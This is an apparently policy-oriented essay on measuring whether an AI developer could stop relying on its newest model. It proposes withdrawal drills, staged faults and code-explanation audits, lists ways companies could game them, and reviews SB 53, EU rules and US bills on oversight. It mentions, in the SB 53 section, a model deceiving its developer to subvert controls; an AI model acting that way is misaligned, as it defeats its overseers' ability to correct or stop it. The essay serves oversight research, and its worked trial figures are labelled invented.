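| Test | What to record | Main cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen teams, or days, without the newest model | Finished work, hours and defects, with and without the model | Slower work | Choose a quiet period, or let other teams run jobs for those without the model |
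| The whole company returns to an older model for a day | Time until normal work resumes, and which systems fail | A day of disruption and perhaps an outage | Warn staff, or exempt awkward systems without saying so |
| Staff repair a staged fault without AI | Share of teams that find it, and how long the repair takes | Engineers' time, and the risk of a real fault | Pick easy faults or the best engineers |
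| A named person explains a random sample of merged code | Share of changes that the person can explain | Perhaps an hour of staff time per change | Let people prepare with the model, or grade generously |

The first test would probably work better if it withheld the newest model from randomly chosen teams rather than on randomly chosen days. An engineer who loses the model on Tuesday can leave the hard work until Wednesday, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

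A one-day return to an older model is too short to measure lost output well. It is mainly useful because it covers shared systems, such as automated code review, which a trial with a few teams would leave unchanged. The company should record when each system was working normally again, and whether anyone had to switch the newest model back on to fix something. It should also count the exemptions, because a report that 95% of systems switched successfully means very little if the company exempted its monitoring and training code.

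The staged fault has a partial precedent. In Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse*, one of DiRT's organizers describes having someone plant bad data in a system and timing how long staff take to notice it. An AI developer could plant a harmless fault in a copy of its training code, then ask several teams to find it without AI and others to find it with an older model. If the teams without AI took three days and the teams with the older model took three hours, the company would know that its ability to repair training code depends heavily on having at least one model it trusts.

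For the last test, someone might draw 100 merged changes at random. The engineer who approved each change would have half an hour, without AI, to explain what it does and what would break if the company removed it. A second engineer would grade the explanation. If 70 of the 100 explanations were good enough, the share of all recent changes that engineers could explain well enough would probably be between 60% and 78%.

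That figure would need a comparison, because engineers also forget code that they and their colleagues wrote by hand. If they could explain only 72% of a similar sample from 2023, the model would not be the main problem. The test also treats every change equally, even though being unable to explain a button's color matters less than being unable to explain who can log in. It would make sense to sample security and training code more heavily.

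### A two-week trial, worked through

Suppose a developer has 40 teams and randomly chooses 20 to lose the newest model for two weeks. They keep the previous one. Before the draw, every team lists more work than it could possibly finish and estimates how many hours each task should take, much as METR's programmers did. These results are invented:

| Estimated hours of work finished per team | Two weeks before | During the trial |
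|---|---|---|
| Teams that kept the newest model | 400 | 440 |
| Teams that lost it | 400 | 374 |

The teams without the newest model finished only 6.5% less than before. But the others finished 10% more, perhaps because a holiday had fallen in the earlier period, and the first group would presumably have improved too. The right comparison is therefore:

374 ÷ 440 = 0.85

The company works at about 85% of its normal speed with the older model. If it withdrew the newest one for four weeks, it would lose 0.6 weeks of progress, plus any time spent rechecking.

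The company could then adjust for hours worked. If the teams without the model had worked 5% longer to keep up, their output per hour would be 0.85 ÷ 1.05, or 81% of normal. It should also compare the two weeks. A speed of 78% in the first week and 92% in the second would suggest that much of the loss came from switching. The same pattern could also mean that teams did their hardest tasks first, which the company could check from the lists.

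The estimate would be imprecise. If a team's output typically varies by about 20% for unrelated reasons, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from roughly 4% to 25%. A difference in defect rates would be even harder to measure. If 8 of 100 changes from one group had defects and 12 of 100 from the other did, that would be weak evidence of any difference, since chance often produces gaps that large.

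Adding more teams would not fix the trial's limitations. The code reviewer and the monitors would still run on the newest model, and colleagues who still had it could answer the teams' questions. Teams might postpone what work they could until after the two weeks. An average could also hide one essential job that nobody managed to do. Because every team would keep the previous model, the company would not learn what would happen if it lost the whole model family.

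Participants would also know what the trial was for. Some might work slowly to protect their access to the model, while others might work harder to show that they don't need it. Someone outside the team could judge whether each task was finished, which would help with exaggerated results but would not show how hard people had tried.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers' internal use of their own models but doesn't require any of these measurements. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

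The public can't read those summaries. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. The law requires a public report on an individual model when the developer makes it available to others, so a model used only inside the company may not need one.

A developer must also tell California within 15 days of discovering that a model has deceived it to subvert the developer's controls, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. The state could therefore learn that a developer had good reason to distrust its model without learning whether the developer could stop using it.

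SB 53 is also weak on verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted law instead requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

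The European Union's code of practice is meant to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Toner and colleagues found that neither the code nor SB 53 did much to make signs of automated AI research visible. They also point out that the AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, where the largest American developers do much of their work.

### Who could collect and check the results

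The developer would have to run most of these tests, because nobody else can take its model away from its staff. But an outsider could choose the date, the teams and the sample of code, which would rule out several of the easiest ways to game the tests. The outsider would also need to see the original records, and Anthropic has already shown METR some non-public data.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for the risks of automated research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further and called for evaluators inside the labs. An evaluator who worked there every day could watch a drill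 as it happened and notice if a team quietly turned the newest model back on, which someone who saw only the final report could not do.

OpenAI believes that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. Such a law would make OpenAI's own disclosures harder to abandon if they became embarrassing. But the figures it has published, such as how long its agents run and how much they cost, mostly describe how it uses its models. A law that required every developer to publish the same figures would not show whether they could stop using their own models.

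Congress was considering three major proposals in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it could miss a model that a company keeps for its own use. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

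Private evaluators may not be better than public ones. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that the framework would let developers release a model if the government's evaluators didn't finish in time. This would be less of a problem for a withdrawal test, because an evaluator could run it at any time.

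### Secrecy, cost and slow effects

Developers will object that publishing the results would help competitors and attackers. An attacker could indeed use a list of systems that fail without the newest model to choose targets. Pfenninger and colleagues faced the same problem and left some details of the hospital's drill out of their paper. A developer could similarly publish, for example, that it works at 85% of its normal speed with its previous model, and show the list of failures only to an evaluator. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the most sensitive metrics in confidence and publish totals for the industry. With so few companies, though, a competitor might be able to work out what each one reported.

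Mandatory reporting could also make companies less forthcoming. Some of the workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that frontier developers had been willing to share information informally. Strict rules could give company lawyers more say over what anyone shares. That seems a good reason to keep the rules short, but a weaker reason to rely on goodwill, since a company is least likely to volunteer a finding that it can't do without its model.

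A trial seems likely to reduce a company's output only slightly. In the invented example, half the teams lose 15% of their output for two weeks, so the whole company loses 0.15 weeks of work, or less than one working day. If the same teams gave up AI altogether and worked half as fast, the company would lose two and a half days. The loss would be larger if the slower teams held up everyone else, and a company-wide drill could also cause outages, as Google's did. A developer unwilling to lose even one day a year to a trial would probably also be reluctant to stop using its model because of a vague suspicion.

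The objection that short trials understate long-run loss is harder to answer, because two weeks is too short to learn whether a company could still train a successor. One option is a longer trial with fewer people. If one team in 20 worked with the older model for six months and lost 15% of its output, the company would lose only about one working day of its total output. But the other 19 teams would keep using the newest model to improve the shared tools, so even this trial would probably understate how hard it would be for everyone to lose the model at once.
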